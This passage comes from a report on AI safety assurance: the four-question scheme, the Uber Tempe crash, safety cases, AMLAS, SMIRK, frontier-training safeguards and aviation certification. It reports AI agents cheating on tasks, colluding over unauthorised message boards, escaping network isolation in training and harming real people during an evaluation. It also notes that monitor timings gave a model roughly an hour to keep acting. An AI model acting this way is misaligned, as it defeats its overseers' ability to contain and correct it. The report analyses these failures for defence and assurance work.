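In all three cases, people failed to stop a problem that had started elsewhere. Human control can also cause harm itself, as in an earlier incident when an Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. But control is mostly a remedy for other failures, so anyone who counts failures by heading will count many of them twice.

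The same questions apply to the remedy. Uber's operator could take over at any time by braking, steering or pressing a knob, and the mechanism worked as required when she finally turned the wheel. But nobody had made sure that she would use it in time.

Suppose Uber had added a remote button to stop its whole fleet. Engineers would need to verify that the cars stop when someone presses it. They would need to validate that stopping is the right response, since a car might be on a railway crossing. And they would need to secure the button, because a stranger who gained access could halt every car at once.

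Safety mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. This was a real engineering problem, but switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

### Dividing the work

These overlaps rule out the four questions as a way to sort failures into separate boxes. They matter much less if the purpose is to decide who should collect which evidence. The Tempe crash shows how different that evidence can be:

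| Question | Evidence someone could have collected | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Comparisons of the software's actions with its design | No relevant fault |
| Validation | Observations of where people walk and cross | People on foot where there is no crosswalk |
| Security | Attempts to alter the software or deceive the sensors | Nothing relevant to this crash |
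| Control | Video of operators at work | An operator who often looked away |

None of these kinds of evidence can replace the others. More software tests would not have revealed what the operator was doing with her phone, and watching her would not have revealed the false assumption about crosswalks. Different people are also able to collect each kind. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on this stretch of road, although a nearby event probably raised the number. A software engineer has little reason to count pedestrians unless assigned to do validation.

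Zhao similarly defends separating safety from security by analogy with medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined but doctors still need separate words for them. He also cites a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work fairly independently and exchange information at set points. His argument concerns only two concepts, but it extends naturally to all four questions.

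The defence has a weakness, though, because a failure can arise between two jobs, where neither covers it. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies. According to Fortune, less than five months before the crash the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Each decision might have looked acceptable to the people who made it, but together they left a distracted operator as the main protection in an emergency. Someone has to be responsible for how the four questions affect one another, as well as for each question. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

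### Other ways to divide the field

Would another division separate the cases better? Researchers have proposed several:

- The Future of Life Institute later drew up a larger map that keeps the four headings and adds foundations, ethics and governance.
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deals with accidents in machine learning. Its five problems are harmful side effects, reward hacking (another name for specification gaming), oversight when people can check only a few results, safe exploration, and distribution shift.
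- Researchers at DeepMind proposed specification, robustness and assurance in 2018. Their "assurance" means monitoring and controlling a system in operation, which is narrower than justified confidence in its properties.
- Dan Hendrycks and colleagues chose robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety in 2021. Alignment means, roughly, getting a system to pursue what people want, and systemic safety concerns the wider setting in which people use it.
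- The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, divides the work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them in operation.

Nobody designed these divisions around the three cases, so placing the cases takes some judgement.

| Division | Tempe | Email assistant | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four questions (2015) | Validation, control | Security, plus verification or validation | All four |
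| Extended map | The same, plus governance | The same | The same, plus governance |
| *Concrete Problems* | Distribution shift, oversight | No clear place | Reward hacking, oversight, safe exploration |
| DeepMind (2018) | Specification, robustness, assurance | Robustness | Specification, assurance |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Robustness, monitoring | Robustness | Alignment, monitoring, systemic safety |
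| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Development, control | Development, control | All three |

None of the divisions puts every case in a single category, so the overlap isn't a fault unique to the 2015 scheme. Serious accidents usually require several things to go wrong, so one accident will usually match several items on any list of possible failures.

The alternatives handle some cases better. A robustness heading covers the email assistant's mistake whether the sender was a thief or a colleague, because the heading doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But engineers who use it may forget to ask what a determined opponent would try next. An alignment heading suits the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI judged to be as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. The 2015 scheme splits the agents' willingness to cheat between validity and long-term control.

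The same incident shows a drawback of dividing the work by stage, as the Singapore Consensus does. OpenAI's agents did the damage while OpenAI was assessing risk, so the assessment needed controls of its own. The 2015 definition of control applies once a system "begins to operate". For an agent with tools, this has to mean its first run, even if the developer never plans to release the agent.

### What the four leave out

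The definition of security covers only unauthorised parties, so it excludes misuse by authorised users. A paying customer can ask the email assistant to write convincing scam letters, and it may comply perfectly. The assistant has then met the requirement to write what users ask for, nobody has broken in, and the person causing the harm is the one in control. Russell and colleagues could place such misuse under validity, because they judge a system by its benefit to society. But ψ would then have to state which requests to refuse, and the scam's targets would need protection from the user's control over the assistant.

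When many agents run together, a theorem about one of them treats the others as part of its environment. Suppose engineers prove, for each of 1,200 agents, that it will not post on an unauthorised message board as long as no other agent does. All 1,200 theorems are true if no agent posts, but they are also true if every agent posts, because the condition in each theorem is then false. The proofs therefore don't rule out the worst outcome, in which every agent violates its requirement.

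To rule it out, engineers would also have to show that no agent posts first. If each has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of doing so, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

After that, none of the theorems constrains the others. OpenAI describes a similar pattern, in which unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note that others found. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted approval and a six-minute deadline. Others read the board and refused to take part.

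Experts were already concerned about such effects. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas, and work on interactions between AI agents consistently ranked highly. Some areas received only three or four ratings, so the results suggest concern but are a poor measure of how strong it was.

The four questions are about a system, but the causes of a failure can lie in the organisation that runs it. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that Uber's safety culture had led to poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to address their complacency. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, cites an analysis of the crash that also found undue pressure to deliver a working product. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) concludes more broadly from real incidents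 that the usual technical vocabulary describes many of the problems, but that a full account also needs the social setting. The Tempe crash supports this conclusion, because calling it a validation failure is accurate but does not explain why nobody at Uber had done the validation.

Uber's one-second delay reduced false alarms but increased the risk to anyone in front of the car. Validation covers whether that tradeoff was right, but not who had the authority to make it. Uber made it, and people walking in Tempe had no say. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of self-driving cars, and the NTSB recommended that the state require applications and have experts evaluate them.

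Russell and colleagues write that people need to decide what good behaviour means in each area of use, and their priorities for legal research include the question of liability for self-driving cars. The Tempe case left much of that question open. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. *What's my role?* calls the settlement a missed opportunity to test who is liable under civil law.

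## Building an assurance case from the four questions

An *assurance case* is a written argument that brings together the evidence on all four questions, which makes the gaps between them easier to find. Engineers call it a *safety case* when the claim is about safety. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A safety case for the car would have had to state who or what would brake in an emergency, and a reviewer could then have asked for evidence that the operator was watching the road.

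### Claims, arguments, evidence and counter-evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of an assurance case. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence*, such as test results, establishes facts. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the makers of the emergency brake claim that it works on wet roads, and their evidence is 1,000 tests on a wet track without a collision. In the argument, they have to explain why the track resembles the roads where people will drive, and why 1,000 tests are enough. Many of the assumptions in φ are hidden in this argument, which is easy to leave out because the connection between the evidence and the claim seems obvious.

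A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the case. For the brake, it could take three forms:

- The claim is false. A car fails to stop on a road covered in wet leaves.
- The evidence is faulty. The testers' speedometer read too high, so the cars were slower than the records show.
- The evidence is accurate but does not support the claim. The track has a rougher surface than ordinary roads.

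A good case records the defeaters that its developers considered and how they dealt with each one.

Most large cases need a diagram, usually drawn in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The table shows its main elements.

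| Element | Shape | Example from the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The car stops before it touches a stationary vehicle |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Speeds of up to 50 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Road and tyres allow a deceleration of 7 m/s² |
| Strategy (an argument) | Parallelogram | Show that the sensor, the software and the brakes each do their part |
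| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Timing records from the braking software |

Arrows connect each goal to the goals or evidence that support it, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. Goals state ψ at various levels of detail, while contexts and assumptions state φ. The notation does not check the reasoning, so the diagram for the brake would look complete even if it omitted the delay between the software and the brakes.

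### AMLAS stage by stage

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at York published *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages has a GSN template that engineers fill in for their own component.

| Stage | What engineers do | Which question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, and in what environment | Validation, in part |
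| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and check that they are the right ones | Validation |
| 3. Data | Specify what the data must contain, collect it and check it | Both: whether the data fit the specification, and whether they represent real use |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it during development | Verification |
| 5. Model verification | Test or formally analyse the finished model against its requirements | Verification |
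| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system, test the whole, and plan for monitoring assumptions in use | Both, with a little control |

In the third stage, engineers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a pedestrian detector, photographs from a country that drives on the other side of the road might not be relevant, and a set taken only in summer would be incomplete. Engineers also divide the data into three sets. Developers train on the first and use the second to choose between versions of the model. They do not see the third until the fifth stage, because repeated tests on it would let them tune the model to it unintentionally.

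If a stage fails, the engineers go back to an earlier one. For example, if the detector misses children during the fifth stage, they may need more images of children from the third stage, or a requirement about children that was missing from the second.

AMLAS starts from safety requirements already written for the whole system. If those requirements cover vehicles but omit pedestrians, a component can pass all six stages and the car could still hit pedestrians. No stage deals specifically with attackers or with people's ability to intervene, so those arguments belong elsewhere in the case for the whole system.

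### SMIRK, a public example

Manufacturers rarely publish a complete safety case. Markus Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, partly to publish one, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is deliberately small, essentially one pedestrian crossing a straight, empty rural road in clear daylight.

SMIRK's radar looks for objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian, and SMIRK brakes if it finds one. The system's main safety requirement is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned this into numerical requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians:

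- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It reports a false pedestrian in no more than 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian in at most one of the five.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and processes at least ten images a second.

These numbers need validation as well as verification. At ten images a second, detecting a false pedestrian in 0.1% of images would mean 36 false detections an hour, which would make the car undriveable if each one caused an emergency stop. The requirement is reasonable only because the network's output doesn't matter unless the radar has already found an object.

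The requirement on sequences is stricter than it looks. If the component missed the pedestrian in each image independently 7% of the time, it would miss at least two out of five in about 4% of sequences, four times the limit. To meet the limit, it would need a miss rate of about 3.3%. Successive images are also very similar, so if the network misses a pedestrian once, it is likely to miss them again. If it always missed the pedestrian in either all five images or none, the miss rate could be no higher than 1%.

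Borg and colleagues generated the data in a simulator, which tracks every pedestrian's position and can therefore label the images automatically. They varied how the pedestrians looked and moved, and added simple geometric shapes as objects that SMIRK should not brake for. They tested the component on images not used in training, both overall and for subsets such as distant pedestrians, and then tested the whole system on simulated roads. They judged the results good enough to support the safety claim within SMIRK's small domain. These simulated tests do not cover real cameras, and Borg and colleagues do not claim that SMIRK is ready for a real car.

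SMIRK's monitor for unfamiliar inputs is a second network, an *autoencoder*, trained to compress and rebuild images from the training data. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the error is above a threshold, SMIRK treats the supposed pedestrian as unlike those in its training data and does not brake.

This prevents some false alarms, but it makes missed pedestrians more likely. Many systems respond to an unfamiliar input by slowing down or handing over to a person, whereas SMIRK keeps driving. A woman pushing a bicycle might look unfamiliar to a monitor trained on people walking. She never appears within SMIRK's domain, so the safety case is still valid, but anyone who widened the domain would have to reconsider what the monitor should do.

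### Adding security and control

AMLAS covers verification and much of validation. The following claims are a draft of what else a real car would need.

| Question | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The car runs only software and settings that the manufacturer has approved | Tests in which outside experts try to install altered updates | Someone steals the key that the manufacturer uses to sign updates |
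| Security | Nobody can use printed patterns or false radar signals, within stated limits, to cause a missed pedestrian or a false stop | Attacks designed against the radar, the network and the monitor together | An attack that combines methods the testers tried only separately |
| Control | A driver can cancel a false stop in time to avoid a rear-end collision | Trials with drivers who do not expect the car to brake | Most drivers react only after the car has nearly stopped |
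| Control | The manufacturer notices a dangerous fault in use and can disable the function within a day | Practice drills and records from cars on the road | Some cars have no network connection |

Writing these claims down exposes a conflict with the existing case. The monitor helps SMIRK meet its requirement about false stops, but it also gives an attacker another target. An attacker who wants the car to hit someone can make the monitor reject that person, perhaps with an unusual pattern on a coat, even if the network detects them.

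The third claim may be false, since a driver is not in control during the first moments of braking. If the trials show this, the designers could reduce the braking force until a second sensor confirms the pedestrian. They would then have to test again whether the car stops in time.

### Cars that take spoken instructions

Some newer driving systems combine cameras with a language model and accept instructions from a passenger, such as "overtake that lorry". SMIRK's case has no claims about instructions because SMIRK doesn't take any. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable arguments for systems that do, and applies them to SimLingo. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other supports the claim that it accepts safe ones.

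Both arguments divide the claim into nine situations, including junctions, lane changes and reversing. An instruction such as "reverse" can be harmless in an empty car park but deadly with a child behind the car. Standard hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extend it to describe what should happen after a safe instruction. Without the second claim, a car could have a perfect safety record by ignoring every instruction, which would leave the passenger with no control.

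The claim about dangerous instructions covers misuse by an authorised user, which the 2015 definition of security leaves out. However, the case describes SimLingo only in a simulator with one camera. Part of the reason for accepting safe instructions is also specific to that setting, where the car must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points.

The procedure has a more general weakness. In its last step, the team searches the system's documents for evidence to support each remaining goal, so the team may never look for defeaters.

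### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a case has one main claim for each of the four questions, and reviewers are 95% sure of each. The system is acceptable only if all four are true. If the claims are independent, the probability of this is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

If the four claims are not independent, the probability that all of them are true is at least 80%. Each claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. It reaches 20% only if no two claims are ever false together. If the four claims are always true or false together, the probability that all of them are true is 95%.

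Adding claims greatly lowers the probability that all of them are true. With 20 claims at 95% each, that probability is 36% if the claims are independent, and its lower limit is zero if they may not be. To guarantee 95% for the whole case, reviewers would have to be 99.75% sure of each claim. They may also doubt whether the claims are sufficient. With four claims, an additional 5% doubt, for a hazard that nobody thought of, lowers the limit from 80% to 75%.

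The lower limit holds only if the 95% figures are right, and shared evidence can make them all wrong at once. Suppose reviewers assigned all four figures assuming that the simulator is realistic, but there is a 10% chance it is not. They can then count on only 90% of 81%, or 73%, plus any chance that the claims are true even though the simulator is unrealistic.

Shared evidence also makes a single claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a good component passes a test 90% of the time and a bad one passes 30% of the time. A reviewer who thinks a component is equally likely to be good or bad should be 75% sure that it is good after it passes. Passing a second, independent test with the same pass rates would raise this to 90%. But if the second test uses the same simulated pedestrians and is bound to give the same result as the first, the reviewer should still be only 75% sure.

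Confirmation bias can have an even larger effect. If a team may run the test up to five times and report only a pass, a bad component will get a pass 83% of the time:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A good component will almost always get a reported pass, but a bad one probably will too, so the pass raises the reviewer's confidence that the component is good only from 50% to 55%. The remedy is to record every run, including those the team blames on a faulty set-up.

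In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby treat confirmation bias as a central danger. They want developers and reviewers to search actively for defeaters, and to judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from the alternatives. They also want the claims at each step to imply the conclusion as strictly as possible, with any remaining doubt stated openly. They consider confidence justified when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They turn to probabilities after this, because multiplying them is pointless if the reasoning that connects the claims is wrong.

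In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers need to understand a critical component almost completely and cannot do so for a learned one. They therefore prefer to guard it with simpler, well-understood components, as the small controller supervises the robot in the nuclear store. They concede that a guard in a car often needs machine learning too, since it has to recognise what is on the road. SMIRK has this problem because its pedestrian detector and monitor are both neural networks.

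### Systems without a fixed purpose

SMIRK's developers could describe its operating domain, including the road, the light and the pedestrians, but a general-purpose model has no such domain. Lee and colleagues describe several ways in which this undermines a traditional safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There is often no correct answer to compare its output with, so they may argue that it is no worse than what people used before, which was never certified either. A company that builds a product on another company's model may find that the model has changed without notice, so the safety case no longer describes the current system.

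*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and colleagues, proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why those models are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable. Developers can argue this without listing every use by claiming *inability*. For example, if a model cannot help anyone break into a computer network, it does not matter whether someone asks it to.

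An inability claim no longer holds once the model gains the ability. OpenAI reached this point with Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might have "Critical" hacking ability. A case for such a model has to rest on safeguards, some of which have to work before the model is finished.

### Safeguards during training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had stated since April 2025 that a model reaching a Critical threshold needs adequate safeguards during development, even if no release is planned. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time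 OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI cited preliminary evidence about Astra and the July intrusion into Hugging Face when it introduced stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code and required better evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and use of models with tools. Simple detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity.

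On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover three areas:

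- *Alignment training*: people and AI agents check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. Developers track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which they block further progress. Automated graders do not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide what it is doing.
- *Containment*: developers attack their own sandboxes, using partly trained versions of the model itself, and fix the weaknesses that they find.
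- *Monitoring*: a live system looks for misaligned actions, alerts a person and can pause the run automatically. Developers store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

On 12 October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a broader statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argues that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to help companies establish best practice that could later become formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

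| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI's proposal, September | AISI, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Continuous tests of whether the isolation works | Attacks on sandboxes by partly trained models | Shared practices that could become standards to check against |
| Validation | Small training runs to assess behaviour before the largest one | Review of what training rewards, and of whether models recognise tests | A corrected assumption about when risks begin |
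| Security and containment | Isolation of programs and networks | Stronger sandboxes and research infrastructure | A commitment to secure development |
| Control | Alerts, and teams who can pause a run | Automatic pauses and permanent records | Better oversight of frontier systems |

All three cover the four questions to some degree. The August and September measures are the most specific about containment and control, but much less specific about what a model must do to count as aligned, which is the part of ψ that nobody knows how to write down.

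The timing of the August controls shows why this detail matters. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity appearing in its monitoring. For the most serious alerts, its teams then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false before they were expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep going for an hour, which is how long an earlier OpenAI model had needed to find a weakness in its sandbox.

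In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a "Control Room". According to the Chinese outlet IT Home, it can stop further output from a model within 35 seconds of an instruction. That shortens the final step, but noticing a problem and deciding to act may take a hundred times as long. The automatic pause in the September proposal addresses that delay more directly.

IT Home also reports that on 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get around its network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A month earlier, it had said that its new controls should prevent a single compromise from giving unauthorised internet access. The incident is a possible defeater for that claim, but OpenAI was still introducing the controls. If the affected system had not yet received them,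 the incident would point to a different problem. A public safety case would have let outsiders see whether the system had the new controls.

Developers also need to record failures under the right heading. In October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in a cybersecurity incident. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instruction counts as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. This matches the distinction between security and containment, and developers can use it to identify which part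 of the assurance case to repair.

### Does a frontier safety case deserve the name?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work at York, doubt that AI developers have borrowed much more than the term "safety case". (Habli also helped develop AMLAS.) They reviewed the research before OpenAI made its September proposal. Developers justify safety cases by pointing to the record of such cases in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if developers also adopt the methods behind it.

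Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of frontier safety cases. In engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine by firing birds at it, but the engine is safe because of many earlier design decisions, and the bird test is only one step in the safety argument.

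Feakins and colleagues also found faults in individual cases. In one, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Some cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who decides. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision that the company has already made.

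Instead, they want developers to identify hazards early, remove those they can and reduce the rest. Someone then has to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. UK regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a developer may stop reducing it only when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Their own GSN example addresses models that only pretend to be aligned and models that help people make weapons of mass destruction. It divides the safeguards against these two hazards into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards.

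The objection about timing is convincing, but the comparison with engines goes too far. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength, but nobody can calculate how a change to the training data will affect everything a language model does, so an assurance case for the model has to rely more on tests. It is also hard to decide when reducing a risk further costs too much if nobody can estimate the risk. The example's top claim, that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is as absolute as the claim about cyberattacks that they criticise, although their example does give the supporting reasoning.

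No developer in these exchanges defends making an assurance case only at release. OpenAI accepts much of the objection to doing so in its September proposal, which requires documentation before training continues. But its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and Feakins and colleagues had already warned that separate cases for separate stages can miss how the stages affect each other. OpenAI's November document covers research, internal use and public release together. IT Home reports that OpenAI thinks the measures slow releases but make it more confident about proceeding.

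### Who checks the case

A company that both writes its own safety case and decides whether to accept it risks confirmation bias. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The standard that the National Academies committee applied to NASA's software requires independent checkers to have their own technical judgement, management and budget. The group of OpenAI leaders does not meet this standard, however careful its members are.

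UK parliamentarians discussed independent verification in a November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*. Outside checkers first need access to models, which in Britain depends on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models. They credit AISI's tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but consider this voluntary arrangement under threat.

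The previous months had shown that access could fail. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the UK's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements. A safety case that depends on AISI's tests should list continued access to the models among its assumptions.

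Checkers need assurance of their own. In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk tests, then restricted internet access, began to monitor tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. These are measures for containment, control and validation, much like those OpenAI had to adopt.

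The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders suggested companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own figures to encourage a common measure, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code. Its chief scientist acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until an outside body can run the measurement, a developer could meet the first condition of its safety case simply by asserting that the model is still below the threshold.

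## How aviation, road, medical and weapons rules apply the questions

A developer of frontier models can mostly decide for itself whether its safety case is good enough, while the maker of an aircraft or a medical device usually needs an authority to accept its evidence first. The documents behind these decisions are not equally binding. A law binds everyone it covers. A standard is a technical agreement among engineers, companies and often regulators, and is voluntary until a law, a regulation or a customer requires it. A draft binds nobody, though it can show what an authority will soon expect.

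### Aviation: why tracing fails for learned components

Engineers who write software for aircraft follow DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. They break each requirement into smaller ones until a few lines of code satisfy each one, and they record the links between requirements and code in both directions. They also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests run.

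Suppose a program that recommends cruising altitudes contains the rule "if the aircraft weighs over 60 tonnes, go 2,000 feet lower". A reviewer can trace that rule to a requirement about heavy aircraft. If every test used a 50-tonne aircraft, the coverage report will show that the rule's code never ran.

A trained network could follow the same rule, but the rule would be spread over thousands of parameters, and nobody could say which of them concern weight. Coverage also stops being a useful measure of testing, because every input passes through the same multiplications and additions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore give 100% coverage. The report would show full coverage even if nobody had tested a heavy aircraft.

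EASA's replacement is *learning assurance*. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA defines it as the planned work of finding and correcting errors in a learning process, until there is enough confidence that the component meets its requirements and also copes with new and disturbed inputs. Much of the process resembles AMLAS, from specifying and checking the data to testing the whole system. Engineers also do the following:

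- They keep records that link each version of the model to its data and training run.
- They calculate how much worse the model could do on data it has never seen.
- They freeze the model, convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.

The links now run from a requirement to data and from data to a model version, so a reviewer can ask which images support a claim about heavy rain. These links are weaker than a link to a line of code, because including the images doesn't guarantee that the network learned the right thing from them.

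The limit on how much worse the model could do is called a *generalisation bound*. In the simplest case, engineers test a finished model on n independent examples. With 95% confidence, its true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 examples the margin is 1.2 percentage points, and for a million it is 0.12. The bound assumes that the mix of inputs in flight will match the test data, and somebody has to validate that assumption.

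Those margins help to explain why EASA is cautious. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. A failure that could destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For conventional software, engineers rely on more rigorous development at the higher levels instead of trying to measure such a rate. Tracing is a large part of that rigour. Without it, they would have to rely on statistics, which cannot demonstrate a rate anywhere near one in a billion. EASA will therefore initially accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only below level B, and learning from unlabelled data only at level D or its equivalents. It also does not allow a learned part to have a lower level than the component that contains it.

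The FAA has started from individual projects. In one from Collins Aerospace, a compact neural network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, doing the job of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is level D because the pilot decides. Collins documented the conditions of use, the training and the test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance. This case was unusually easy because a conventional algorithm exists, so engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any flight and compare it with the network's. They can't do that for a network that has to spot obstacles.

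### The aviation drafts

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a joint standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft keeps Boehm's two questions separate. Validation checks that the component's requirements and logical design are correct, complete and suitable for their purpose. Verification checks that the data, the descriptions of how to process the data, and the trained model meet their requirements. The drafters drew on AMLAS, among other sources. The first edition will cover only levels C and D.

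SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish their aviation standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December. Reports on information security and human factors were also drafts with that target date, and one on reinforcement learning was due in June 2027.

The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and doesn't sufficiently cover the model they deploy. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside its intended conditions. The FAA is right that a careful process can produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network may have the same gap as the training data, and only a review of how engineers chose the data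 is likely to reveal it. The FAA's list partly allows for this by including whether the data cover all valid inputs.

In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Until both proposals are final, EASA handles applications by setting special conditions for each project.

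For control, EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have. At level 1 the system assists and the person acts. At level 2 the system can act, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. At level 3A someone monitors it remotely, and at level 3B nobody supervises it. The 2024 paper covers only levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) proposed extending it to level 3 and took comments until August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, but does not specify how many seconds a pilot should have to respond.

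Aviation law already addresses security in part, since Regulation (EU) 2023/203 requires many aviation organisations to manage their information security risks. But the regulation concerns organisations in general, and the guidance on attacks against learned components is still in draft.

### Road vehicles: five documents for one car

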